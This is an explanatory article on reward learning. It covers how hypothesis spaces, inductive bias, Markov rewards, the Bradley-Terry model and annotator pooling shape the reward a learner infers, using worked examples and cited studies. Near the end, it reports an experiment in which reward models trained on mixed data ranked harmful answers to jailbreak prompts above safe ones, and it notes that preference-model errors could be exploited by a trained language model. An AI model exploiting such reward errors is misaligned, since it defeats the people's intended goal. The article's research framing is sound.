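# How a learner's hypothesis space and inductive bias determine the reward function it learns

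## Reward learning, hypothesis spaces and ties between rewards

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program infers a goal from human data instead of receiving it from a programmer. The program learns a reward function, which gives a number to each situation, step or response, where higher is better. Engineers then train a robot, a game-playing program or a language model to score well under that function. They use reward learning because, for many tasks, nobody knows how to write a good reward function by hand, but people can demonstrate the task or say which of two attempts they prefer.

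A learner can return only the reward functions that its design allows, and this set is its hypothesis space. Usually many of these functions fit the data equally well, so the learner also needs a rule for choosing between them. The hypothesis space and this rule together make up the learner's inductive bias. The idea goes back to Tom Mitchell. *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025) recounts that in 1980 he defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the training examples. Mitchell also proved that a learner with no bias can do no better than memorise its examples. Every useful reward learner therefore has an inductive bias, and it matters most in situations that the data did not cover.

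### Rewards, policies and Markov decision processes

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function, a distribution over starting states, a reward function R and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. For a warehouse robot, a state might include where the robot is and what it is holding, and the actions might be movements of its arm and wheels. The transition function gives the probability of each next state after the robot acts, so it can account for a gripper that slips one time in ten. The reward R(s, a, s′) is the number assigned to going from state s to state s′ by taking action a.

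Over a whole run these numbers add up to the return:

G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + γ³R₃ + …

Here R₀ is the reward for the first step, R₁ is the reward for the second, and so on. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now adds 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29 to the return. A policy specifies which action an agent takes in each state, or the probability of each action, and an optimal policy achieves the highest expected return. Q*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards.

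R takes only the current step as input, so nothing earlier in the run can change the reward for that step. Researchers call such a reward Markov. This restriction alone excludes some goals from the hypothesis space.

Language models fit the same scheme in a simpler form. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat the prompt as the state and the whole response as the action. Many methods then treat each prompt as a separate one-step problem, so the reward is a score r(x, y) for response y to prompt x.

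### Learning from demonstrations and from comparisons

Inferring a reward function from observed behaviour goes by the name of inverse reinforcement learning. It needs a behavioural model, that is, an assumption about how a person's behaviour follows from their reward function. The simplest assumption is that the person acts optimally. People make mistakes, though, and have limited information, so many algorithms assume noisy optimality instead. The common version is Boltzmann rationality:

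P(a in state s) = exp(β·Q*(s, a)) / Σ exp(β·Q*(s, a′)), where the sum runs over all available actions a′

The person may take any action but takes better actions more often. The positive number β sets how reliable they are. When β is near zero they act almost at random, and when it is large they almost always take the best action. With β = 1 and two actions whose Q* values differ by 1, the person takes the better one about 73 per cent of the time. A difference of 2 raises that to 88 per cent.

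A Boltzmann-rational agent's mistakes help a learner infer its reward. A perfect agent always takes the better action, however small its advantage, so its behaviour reveals only which action is better. A Boltzmann-rational agent sometimes takes the worse action, and how often it does so also reveals how much better the other action is. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly which changes to a reward leave each kind of behaviour the same, and the noisy behaviour narrows down the possible rewards more than the perfect behaviour does. For a human demonstrator, all of this holds only if the person's errors follow the Boltzmann formula.

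Comparisons are the other main source. A person looks at two responses, or two recordings of a robot, and says which is better. The standard assumption here is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also gives the Bradley-Terry formula in terms of strengths: each item has a positive strength exp(r), and its chance of winning is its share of the pair's combined strength. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) derive the same formula from a model in which a judge perceives each option's reward plus a random error and picks the option with the higher total. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve, the judge's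 choice probabilities are given by the Bradley-Terry formula. This formula has the same form as the Boltzmann formula with two options and β = 1.

To train on comparisons, engineers look for a reward function that makes the recorded preferences most probable. There is generally more than one, because the predicted preference between A and B depends only on the difference r(A) − r(B). Scores of 1 and 2, for example, predict the same preferences as scores of 101 and 102. Zeng and colleagues point out that the best-fitting reward is unique only when the reward of some reference action is known.

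For language models, the learner is usually a reward model, a neural network that scores responses. Engineers make one by replacing a language model's output layer with a small component that produces a single number. In the linear version that Liu and colleagues describe, the base model turns the prompt and response into a list of numerical features, φ(x, y), and the reward is a weighted sum of them. A Llama model with 7 billion parameters produces 4,096 features. If φ stays fixed and there are fewer comparisons than features, infinitely many settings of the weights give the same predicted preferences on the training data. In practice, engineers usually train the whole network, including φ, which leaves even more ways to fit the comparisons.

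### The feasible set and the choice rule

Demonstrations and comparisons can be described in the same way. Skalse and Abate model a data source as a map f from reward functions to data, where f(R) is the data that a person with reward R would produce. For demonstrations this is a policy, and for comparisons it is a pattern of preferences. The learner receives x = f(R*), where R* is the true reward, and returns some reward R_H for which f(R_H) = x. This idealisation assumes unlimited data, so a larger sample from the same source cannot remove any ambiguity that remains.

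The feasible set contains every reward consistent with the observed data. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) defines this set for the common kinds of feedback. If the learner assumes that a demonstrator is optimal, the set contains every reward under which the demonstrated policy achieves the highest possible return. That includes a reward of zero everywhere, under which every policy is optimal. For a single comparison without noise, the set contains every reward that gives the preferred trajectory at least as high a return as the other. Each further piece of feedback has its own feasible set, and only the rewards that lie in all of these sets are consistent with the combined feedback.

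A choice rule then selects one survivor. Written as a function I, it takes data x and returns a reward function, and it satisfies

f(I(x)) = x

so the reward it returns would have produced the data the learner received. Skalse and Abate call I itself an inductive bias. "Choice rule" is the narrower and safer name, because the hypothesis space is also part of the bias. Sometimes a designer states the rule openly, for instance as a penalty on complicated rewards. Often nobody states it, and it follows from the starting weights and the training algorithm.

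Lazzati and Metelli criticize most existing methods for drawing an arbitrary member of the feasible set and treating it as the true reward. They propose instead to choose the output that minimizes the worst-case loss over all rewards in the feasible set. If the desired output is itself a reward function, the one chosen this way sometimes lies outside the feasible set. A designer could therefore drop the condition f(I(x)) = x, although nearly all of the literature keeps it.

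A tie between rewards is harmless if every feasible reward leads to the same result in the intended use. Someone who wants only an optimal policy can use any reward that has the right optimal policies. Skalse and Abate find that, for the standard behavioural models, the ambiguity is harmless as long as the learnt reward is used only in the environment where it was learnt. They also prove limits on what any choice rule can guarantee in other environments.

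The framework also covers a learner that makes a false assumption about people. If a person's behaviour follows a map g but the learner assumes f, the learner returns a reward R_H with f(R_H) = g(R*), which may differ a good deal from R*. Researchers call f misspecified in this case. They also call a hypothesis space misspecified if it does not contain the true reward.

### Missing, tied or seldom found

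A small example separates the ways in which a learner can fail to return the true reward. A robot sorts items, and its training data give some items a reward of 1 and the rest a reward of 0. Every rewarded item is both red and round. Every other item is neither. The hypothesis space consists of linear rewards,

r = w₁·colour + w₂·shape

where colour is 1 for red and 0 otherwise, and shape is 1 for round and 0 otherwise. The unrewarded items score 0 whatever the weights are. The rewarded items score 1 whenever w₁ + w₂ = 1, and that line is the feasible set. It contains the reward for colour alone (1, 0), the reward for shape alone (0, 1), the even split, and stranger members such as (3, −2), under which roundness counts against an item.

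Suppose the person who supplied the data wants only items that are both red and round. The true reward is then 1 for those items and 0 for all others. No pair of weights produces this reward, because weights that give 0 to a red-only item and 0 to a round-only item also give 0 to an item that is both. The hypothesis space therefore doesn't contain the true reward, yet every reward on the line fits the training data perfectly, so zero training error is no evidence that the space is large enough.

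The problem appears only when the data include other items. Suppose the data now contain one item of each sort, with reward 0 for the red-only and the round-only item. The weights with the smallest squared error are ⅓ and ⅓, so the item the person wants scores ⅔ and the two they don't want score ⅓ each. Adding more items in the same proportions would not change these weights. Lafon and Thomas (2024), in *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning*, use the term approximation error for the error that remains even for the best member of the space. A larger space can remove it, for example one with a third feature equal to colour times shape.

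Now suppose the person cares only about colour. The true reward (1, 0) is in the space and fits the data, but it is tied with other rewards, such as (0, 1), that fit equally well. A million more items of the two familiar sorts would not break the tie, but a single red-only item with a reward of 1 would, because (1, 0) is the only point on the line that gives that item the right score.

Training may seldom find the true reward even when the hypothesis space contains it. This is the usual worry with large neural networks, which can represent an enormous range of functions. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) brings together several lines of evidence that such networks lean towards simple functions when inputs and outputs consist of 0s and 1s. If what a person wants is complicated, this bias makes the true reward harder to learn. Sometimes training fails to reach the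 true reward even though the data favour it. Lafon and Thomas call the gap between what the training procedure returns and the best fit to the data the optimisation error, which they distinguish from approximation error. Enlarging the space would not help here. Any remedy lies in how the engineers train the network or in what it learnt beforehand.

Which of these failures is more likely depends partly on the learner's design. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, recommends a flexible hypothesis space with a soft preference for simpler solutions over a space with hard limits. A reward learner designed this way is less likely to exclude the true reward, but the reward it learns depends much more on the soft preference, which is harder to inspect than a list of features.

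### How a change of units settles a tie

In the tied case, a learner trained by gradient descent from zero weights ends at the point (0.5, 0.5) on the line w₁ + w₂ = 1. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly moves the weights a little in the direction that most reduces the error. With squared error, each item moves the weights by its feature values times the amount by which its score falls short, times a small step size. Unrewarded items have feature values of 0, so they don't move the weights. Rewarded items have feature values of (1, 1), so both weights grow from zero at the same rate and stop at 0.5. A red-only item and a round-only item therefore each score 0.5.

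Suppose a programmer had coded colour as 2 for red instead of 1. Rewarded items now have the values (2, 1), and the weights fit if 2w₁ + w₂ = 1. With a step size of 0.1, the first update takes the weights from (0, 0) to (0.2, 0.1), where a rewarded item scores 0.5. The second takes them to (0.3, 0.15), where it scores 0.75. Each update halves the gap between the score and 1, and the weights settle at 0.4 and 0.2. A red-only item then scores 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, and a round-only item scores 0.2. The learned reward for redness is now four times that for roundness, only because colour is measured in a different unit.

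Other codings push the result about in the same way:

| Code for red | Weight on colour | Weight on shape | Score, red only | Score, round only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.099 | 0.0099 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The pattern arises because every move is a multiple of (2, 1), so the weights can move only along the straight line through zero in that direction. That line meets the line of fitting weights at a right angle, so the meeting point is the closest fitting point to zero. Gradient descent therefore returns the smallest weights that fit, where the size of a pair of weights is the square root of w₁² + w₂². Lafon and Thomas prove this for linear problems with more weights than data points, provided the step size is small enough. Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*,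 states that from any starting point, the learner ends at the fitting weights closest to where it began. The starting weights are therefore part of the choice rule too. For example, with red coded as 1 and a start at (0.6, 0), the learner would end at (0.8, 0.2).

The change of units affected only the choice rule. That rule favours small weights, and doubling the code for red halves the weight that colour needs to produce a given score. The hypothesis space and the feasible set stayed the same, because under either coding the learner can represent the same scoring rules and the data require only that the red-only score and the round-only score add up to 1. Engineers can also impose a preference for small weights explicitly by adding a penalty on their size, as in ridge regression, and the penalty would depend on the units in the same way.

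The same thing happens when a reward is learned from comparisons. Suppose that in every comparison, a red, round item wins against an item that is neither. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a larger gap in scores always makes these preferences more probable, so the weights grow without limit. According to Vardi, their ratio approaches that of the smallest weights that keep every winner ahead by at least a fixed margin. With red coded as 2, this ratio is again 2 to 1, which gives a red-only item four times the score of a round-only one.

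The network's architecture also affects which reward is learned, even when the set of functions it can represent stays the same. Vardi describes networks that multiply several layers of weights together, feature by feature, and still compute only linear functions. When trained for long enough on comparisons like these, such networks tend towards sparse solutions, in which few features have non-zero weights. For two layers, the relevant measure of size is the sum of the absolute weights. With red coded as 2, the smallest weights by that measure that give a margin of 1 are (0.5, 0), so training tends towards a reward that depends on colour alone and gives a round-only item a value of zero. How close training gets to this solution depends on how large the initial weights are and when the engineers stop.

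Real networks seldom receive a feature such as colour in units that someone chose, but some features are easier to extract from the input than others, and this seems to have much the same effect as a larger unit. In the experiments in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023), when two features predicted the label equally well, networks relied more on the one that was easier to extract. If it was easier by a large enough margin, they relied more on it even when it predicted the label less well. One image-recognition network did this when the less predictive feature covered more pixels.

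## Tasks and preferences that the usual forms of reward cannot express

A learner can select only from the rewards in its hypothesis space, and designers usually narrow that space before collecting any data. Engineers who train robots or game-playing programs tend to assume a Markov reward, while those who train language models tend to assume that one score per response explains every comparison. Each assumption rules out some goals that people could have, and the learner cannot learn those goals even with more data.

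### Three ways to define a task

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) examined the reward hypothesis, an assumption behind most uses of reward. Richard Sutton stated it in 2004 as the claim that everything we mean by a goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number received at each step. Abel and colleagues imagine a designer, Alice, who knows what task she wants done, and a learning agent, Bob, who will maximise any reward she writes down. They ask whether Alice can always find a Markov reward that conveys her task to Bob.

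The question needs a definition of "task" that does not already mention reward. They use three:

- **A set of acceptable policies.** Alice lists the policies she would accept. A reward expresses the task if all the listed policies achieve the highest possible expected return from the starting state and every other policy achieves less.
- **An ordering of policies.** Alice ranks some policies above others and may leave some pairs unranked. A reward expresses the task if the expected returns respect her ranking.
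- **An ordering of trajectories.** A trajectory is the record of states and actions in one run. Alice ranks trajectories of a fixed length, and their returns must respect that ranking.

The orderings let Alice express more than a list of good policies does. Suppose a small grid has a goal in one cell and a fire in another. If the task is only to reach the goal as fast as possible, a robot that walks into the fire and a robot that never moves count as equal failures. An ordering can rank the idle robot higher.

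For each of the three definitions, Abel and colleagues proved that some tasks in some environments have no Markov reward that expresses them.

### The same action in both states

Suppose a robot travels back and forth between two corridors, and in each it can keep left or keep right. People in the building can get used to either side, so the owner accepts a robot that always keeps left or one that always keeps right, but not one that keeps left in one corridor and right in the other.

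Suppose some Markov reward made always-left and always-right both optimal from every state. A policy is optimal from every state exactly when it takes, in each state, an action with the highest Q*. Since always-left is optimal, keeping left has the highest Q* in both corridors. Since always-right is optimal, keeping right also has the highest Q* in both corridors. The two actions are therefore tied:

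Q*(corridor 1, left) = Q*(corridor 1, right)

Q*(corridor 2, left) = Q*(corridor 2, right)

A robot that keeps left in corridor 1 and right in corridor 2 then also takes a best action in each state, so it is optimal too. The same is true of a robot that keeps right in corridor 1 and left in corridor 2. Therefore, no Markov reward can make the two acceptable policies optimal without also making the two unacceptable ones optimal.

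This argument doesn't depend on how the robot moves between corridors or how strongly it discounts later rewards, so changing either would not help. Abel and colleagues prove the corresponding result for the opposite task, which requires a different action in each state. They note in their appendix that no Markov reward can express this task, whether the return is measured from the starting state alone or from every state.

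The owner could instead require only that the acceptable policies be nearly optimal and that both beat the two mixtures. Abel and colleagues also define this looser standard, and it allows reward to express some additional tasks, but not this one. Suppose always-left is optimal and always-right is slightly worse. Then switching from right to left is an improvement in at least one corridor. Making only that switch produces a mixture that does at least as well as always-right, but the owner required always-right to beat both mixtures.

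Ranking trajectories fails for an even simpler reason. Consider one pass through corridor 1 and then corridor 2. The two acceptable trajectories have returns

r(1, left) + γ·r(2, left) and r(1, right) + γ·r(2, right)

and the two mixed ones have returns

r(1, left) + γ·r(2, right) and r(1, right) + γ·r(2, left)

Both pairs add up to the same total, so the acceptable trajectories cannot both score higher than the mixed ones.

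In all these versions, the right action in one corridor depends on the robot's choice in the other. A Markov reward can make an action good or bad in a given state, but it cannot make it good only if the robot does the same thing elsewhere.

### An algorithm that finds a reward or reports that none exists

Alice does not have to find such a proof for every task. For small environments, Abel and colleagues give algorithms that return a suitable Markov reward whenever one exists and otherwise report that there is none. For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm first works out how often each policy takes each action in each state, counting later visits for less:

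ρ(s, a) = Σ γᵗ · P(the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t)

The expected return of the policy is then the sum of ρ(s, a)·R(s, a) over all states and actions. The visit counts ρ depend on the policy and the environment but not on the reward, so they are fixed numbers and only the values of R are unknown. Alice's requirements therefore become linear equations and inequalities in R, where all acceptable policies must have equal returns and each unacceptable policy must have a return lower by at least some margin ε. Linear programming, a standard method, finds the R that makes ε as large as possible. If the largest ε is above zero, the algorithm outputs that R, and if it is zero, no reward function meets Alice's requirements.

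The number of unacceptable policies grows exponentially with the number of states, so the algorithm checks only those that differ from an acceptable policy in a single state, which Abel and colleagues call the fringe. With four states and three actions there are 81 deterministic policies, but each differs from only eight others in a single state. Checking the fringe is enough because any policy can be turned into an optimal one through a series of single-state changes, none of which lowers the return. A series that starts at an unacceptable policy and ends at an acceptable one must pass through the fringe, so if every fringe policy is worse than the acceptable ones, every other unacceptable policy is too.

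For the corridors, both mixtures lie on the fringe and the largest possible margin is zero, so the algorithm reports that no reward exists. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)* suggests using this result to test whether the state description has too little detail for the task.

The algorithms run in polynomial time if the reward may take any numerical value. Abel and colleagues prove that if Alice restricts the reward to a finite list of values, such as 0 and 1, finding a reward for an ordering of policies becomes NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

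Alice can also combine the requirements from several environments and look for one reward that works in all of them. Sometimes each environment has a suitable reward but no single reward suits them all. For example, suppose Alice wants action 1 in state X and action 2 in state Y, and the reward can depend only on the state. In one environment, this behaviour keeps the agent in X and moves it out of Y, so she should reward being in X. In the other, the effects of the actions are swapped, so she should reward being in Y. If the reward could also depend on the action, she could give 0 for the wanted action in each state and −1 for the other, which would work in both environments.

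### How many tasks a Markov reward can express

To see how common the problem is, Abel and colleagues generated random tasks in small random environments and ran the algorithm on 200 tasks per setting. The standard setting had four states, three actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and two acceptable policies. In nearly every setting, Markov rewards could not express some of the tasks. The share they could express fell as the number of acceptable policies grew, and most strikingly as those policies became less alike. It was higher under the looser standard of near-optimality. Abel and colleagues warn that these trends may depend on the environments they chose.

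The argument about the corridors also shows exactly what share of tasks of the standard size a Markov reward can express, if the two acceptable policies, and no others, must be optimal from every state. When the two policies differ in two or more states, mixing their actions produces further optimal policies, so no reward can single out the pair. When they differ in only one state, a reward of 0 for every action that either policy takes and −1 for all other actions makes only those two optimal. The 81 policies form 3,240 pairs, and 324 of these differ in exactly one state. A Markov reward can therefore express 10 per cent of these tasks, compared with 100 per cent of tasks with a single acceptable policy.

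These percentages show that the corridor task is not a rare exception among the tasks one could write down. They don't measure how often a Markov reward fails for the tasks people care about, because people don't choose goals by drawing policies at random.

### Which preferences a Markov reward can express

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what a person's preferences must be like for a Markov reward to express them. They start with preferences over histories, meaning records of what an agent observed and did, and over gambles between histories. Their theorem has five conditions:

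1. **Completeness.** Given any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
2. **Transitivity.** If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. **Independence.** If A is at least as good as B, this stays true when the same chance of C is mixed into both.
4. **Continuity.** If B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
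5. **Temporal γ-indifference.** Putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the gap in value between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which may depend on the step.

If the discount factor may vary from step to step, a Markov reward can express the preferences if and only if all five conditions hold. The corridor task breaks the fifth. The owner prefers keeping left in corridor 2 after a left in corridor 1, and keeping right after a right. A factor between 0 and 1 can shrink or remove the gap between two histories, but it cannot reverse their order.

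The first four conditions are the usual axioms of expected utility theory, and they already guarantee a utility u for each whole history. Bowling and colleagues point out that one can then define the reward for a step as the amount it adds:

r(step, given history h) = u(h followed by the step) − u(h)

Any preferences that satisfy the first four conditions can therefore be expressed by a reward, though that reward may depend on everything that happened before. Two corridors and two actions give four possible combinations at each step, so ten steps give 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, possible histories. A learner that has to estimate a separate value for each history would need an enormous amount of data. For this reason, Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards based on full histories are a reasonable target for learning.

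Usually the state needs to record much less. If it also records the side the robot last kept to, a reward of 1 for keeping to the same side again is Markov, and the robot does best by picking a side and sticking to it. In a summary of the same work, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021) describe a robot that should go all the way round a grid, either clockwise or anticlockwise. The state then has to record which way the robot was already going. *Rewarding Behaviors* describes an algorithm that adds such information to the state automatically when a designer states the reward as a formula about the past.

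Each extra yes-or-no fact can double the number of states, so remembering ten of them can multiply it by 1,024. A designer who adds facts by hand must also know which ones matter. A richer state also makes reward learning harder, because more rewards can fit the same data. Suppose the learner watches a robot that keeps left in both corridors. With the original state, it could conclude that left is better. With the richer state, it could also conclude that the robot is rewarded for choosing the same side both times. The hypothesis space now includes the true reward, but another reward fits the data equally well.

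A richer state also helps express some attitudes to risk. Suppose an agent receives 0 or 1 from a coin toss and then chooses 0 or 1. If it always chooses 1, its total is 1 or 2, with average 1.5 and variance 0.25. If it chooses the opposite of what the coin gave, its total is always 1. Someone who judges plans by their average minus more than twice their variance prefers the second plan, but the agent can follow it only if its state records the coin's result. Bowling and colleagues find that goals of this kind violate the fifth condition and that a richer state fixes the violation.

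Memory does not help with goals that break the earlier conditions. Suppose a company wants as many deliveries as possible, subject to a limit on the average number of collisions. Plan A stays within the limit. Plan B makes more deliveries but exceeds it, so the company prefers A. Now suppose a coin flip decides between each plan and a very safe plan C. If both mixtures stay within the limit, the company prefers the one containing B, because it makes more deliveries on average. This reversal violates independence. Bowling and colleagues show that such constrained goals can violate continuity too. I think these cases are at least as much a reason to doubt that every goal must satisfy independence as to call the company's goal irrational, because limits of this kind are common in engineering and law.

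Some people also reject completeness. They may believe that justice and mercy cannot always be compared, which is different from being indifferent between them. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that a reward function cannot encode goals that allow for incomparable values or values without a common measure.

### Other ways to state an objective

A designer can also give up Markov rewards and state the objective in another form. Subramani, Williams and colleagues, in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 forms by asking which orderings of policies each can produce. They settled the question for all 289 ordered pairs. Several of the practical options go beyond Markov rewards in one direction and have gaps of their own:

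| Form of objective | What it can express | What it cannot express |
|---|---|---|
| Reward machine: a reward with a finite memory | Rewards that depend on selected facts about the past | Objectives that jump in value after a tiny change of policy |
| Linear temporal logic: a formula that is true or false of a whole run | Conditions such as "always left or always right" | A strict ranking of three deterministic policies in a deterministic environment |
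| Limit-average reward: the average reward over an endless run | Goals that concern only the long run | A preference between policies that differ only early on |

Other forms apply a further function to the expected return, so they can express a goal such as "succeed at least half the time, and beyond that I don't care". Giving each trajectory a value and averaging the results cannot express this goal, because a higher chance of the better trajectory always raises the average.

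The most expressive forms are difficult to use. One of them combines many Markov rewards, and to be fully expressive it needs a separate reward for every combination of state, action and next state, which means 48 rewards for four states and three actions. Subramani and colleagues suspect that no general method can optimise the forms they rank as most expressive, though they did not measure how hard each form is to optimise. They found only preliminary work on learning reward machines, temporal-logic formulas or limit-average rewards from data, so a designer who uses something other than Markov rewards cannot rely on most existing reward-learning methods.

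### A cycle that no single score can fit

For language models, where a whole response usually counts as one step, the Markov restriction hardly matters, but the restriction to one score per response does. Consider three responses that differ in accuracy, clarity and brevity:

| Response | Accuracy | Clarity | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Suppose a judge compares two responses on whichever quality differs most between them. She prefers A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its brevity, and C to A for its clarity. If she applies this rule correctly 90 per cent of the time, her preferences form a cycle. No scores r can match this cycle, because they would have to satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A).

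The Bradley-Terry model still returns an answer. At its best fit, the predicted number of wins for each response equals the actual number. Suppose the judge compares each pair 100 times. A wins 90 times against B and 10 times against C, for 100 wins out of 200. B and C also win 100 out of 200. Equal scores predict a 50 per cent chance in every comparison and so give these totals. The fit maximises the log-likelihood, which has only one peak apart from adding the same constant to every score, so equal scores are the best fit.

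We can check this with a ranking that gets two of the three preferences right. Scores of 1, 0 and −1 for A, B and C predict that A beats B 73 per cent of the time, B beats C equally often, and C beats A only 12 per cent of the time, although the true figure for C beating A is 90 per cent. The average loss, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability given to the judge's actual choice, is 0.92, compared with 0.69 for equal scores and 0.33 for a model that predicted the true probabilities.

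More comparisons or a larger network would not close the gap between 0.69 and 0.33 as long as the network produces one score per response. A judge who was indifferent between all three responses would also lead the network to learn equal scores, so an engineer who looked only at the scores could not tell strong cyclic preferences from no preferences.

Cycles can also appear when every individual is consistent. Suppose a third of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with two thirds of the votes. Pooling consistent people cannot produce a stronger cycle, because a single ranking can include at most two of these three preferences, which limits the sum of the three probabilities to 2. In the 90 per cent cycle they add up to 2.7, so at least some of the judges must have cyclic preferences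 or change their criteria between comparisons.

### What one score does with pooled annotators

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies the effects of hidden context, which is anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator is, which instructions they received or what mood they were in. Without this information, the reward model must give one score to a response that different people, or the same person at different times, value differently.

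They proved that a Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory that here means the average probability that a response wins against the others. The result assumes unlimited comparisons between pairs drawn uniformly at random, a model that can assign any score to each response, and a penalty on large scores. It follows from the same balance between predicted and actual wins that gave equal scores for the cycle, since the model must give a response a higher score to predict more wins for it.

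The Borda count measures how often people prefer something, not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot that can mention the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Suppose 80 per cent of users have high incomes and would rather see other content. The information is worth −1 to each of them and 20 to each low-income user. On average, mentioning the grant is worth 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2, so it is better to include it. But it loses 80 per cent of comparisons, and the Bradley-Terry fit places it about 1.4 points below the alternative. If the benefit to each low-income user were 2,000 instead of 20, the comparisons and the learned scores would be the same.

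The trouble goes beyond majorities outvoting minorities. Suppose two groups of annotators value three responses as follows:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 (60 per cent) | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Group 2 (40 per cent) | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average value | 6 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Average share of wins | 60% | 70% | 20% |

A has the highest average value, and a 60 per cent majority prefers it to each of the others. But the reward model gives B the highest score, because B wins every comparison with C. If C were not in the data, A would come first. The ranking of two responses can therefore depend on which other responses the engineers included.

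It also gives annotators a reason to lie. If everyone in group 1 pretended to prefer C to B, B's share of wins would drop to 40 per cent and A would rank first. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that voting theorists have long known of this weakness in the Borda count.

Pooling does little harm in some conditions. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the learned ranking matches the ranking by average value if hidden context adds independent random variation of the same kind to each response. They also prove that no method can guarantee this match in general from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Comparisons don't record how strongly people prefer one response to another, and a larger hypothesis space would not supply that information.

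One experiment tested pooling on a public dataset in which annotators judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and honesty and the other half by harmlessness. The reward models' input did not include which standard applied. The trained models then scored pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are requests designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, and the experimenters counted how often the harmful response scored higher than the safe one.

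| Training data | Type of score | Harmful response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | Single | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | Single | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | Single | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both | Distribution | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both | Distribution, low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The model trained on both kinds of data kept most of its accuracy on helpfulness but scored the harmful response higher about a quarter of the time. In the last two rows, the model estimates a distribution of scores for each response instead of one number. A wide distribution suggests that people disagree about the response or that different standards rate it differently. Ranking each response by the bottom 1 per cent of its distribution helped with jailbreaks, while using the distribution in the ordinary way did not. This ranking penalises answers that score well by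 one standard and badly by another. The designer has to decide how cautious to be, because the comparisons don't determine it.

A distribution of scores cannot reproduce the 90 per cent cycle either. Each draw of scores for the three responses puts them in some order, so the sum of the probabilities still cannot exceed 2.

### General preference models and their cost in data

A general preference model takes a prompt and two responses together and estimates the probability that a person would prefer one response to the other, without scoring each separately. It can represent the cycle exactly because its three probabilities need not come from a common set of scores. It does not identify a best response, since a cycle has none. Some training methods instead look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the 90 per cent cycle, that policy chooses A, B and C equally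 often.

The extra freedom means there is more to learn. With K responses, a model that gives each response a single score has K − 1 independent differences to estimate, while an unrestricted preference model has K(K − 1)/2 separate probabilities. For 100 responses, that is 99 compared with 4,950.

Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, work out a simple case of this cost in a paper from October 2026. They assume that single scores would have been enough, with the true probability that response i beats response j equal to ½ + rᵢ − rⱼ. This is a straight-line version of the Bradley-Terry model. People compare every pair n times. The general method estimates each pair's probability from its own n comparisons. The single-score method estimates each response's score from its results against all the others and then takes differences. With probability at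 least 1 − δ, the largest error over all pairs is at most

general method: √( log(K(K − 1)/δ) / (2n) )

single scores: √( 2(K − 1)·log(2K/δ) / (nK²) )

The first bound is larger by a factor of order √K, because each score draws on K − 1 sets of comparisons while each separate probability draws on one. With n = 100 and δ = 0.05, the bounds come out as follows:

| Responses | Total comparisons | Bound, general method | Bound, single scores |
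|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4,500 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 495,000 | 0.25 | 0.04 |

Formenti and colleagues argue that this leaves more room for errors that a language model trained against the preference model could exploit. But the comparison is between upper bounds, and the actual errors could be closer together. The general method in the example also learns about each pair separately, whereas a neural network that reads both responses can apply what it learns from one pair to others. How much of the √K penalty remains for such a network is an open question.

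They trained five preference models on separate parts of a dataset, with a language model standing in for the human judges. The average of the five predictions picked the wrong response in 24.3 per cent of new comparisons, and in 40.6 per cent of the tenth where the models disagreed most. Engineers could use such disagreement to decide where to collect more human judgements, which would reduce the cost of gathering the extra data that a general model needs.

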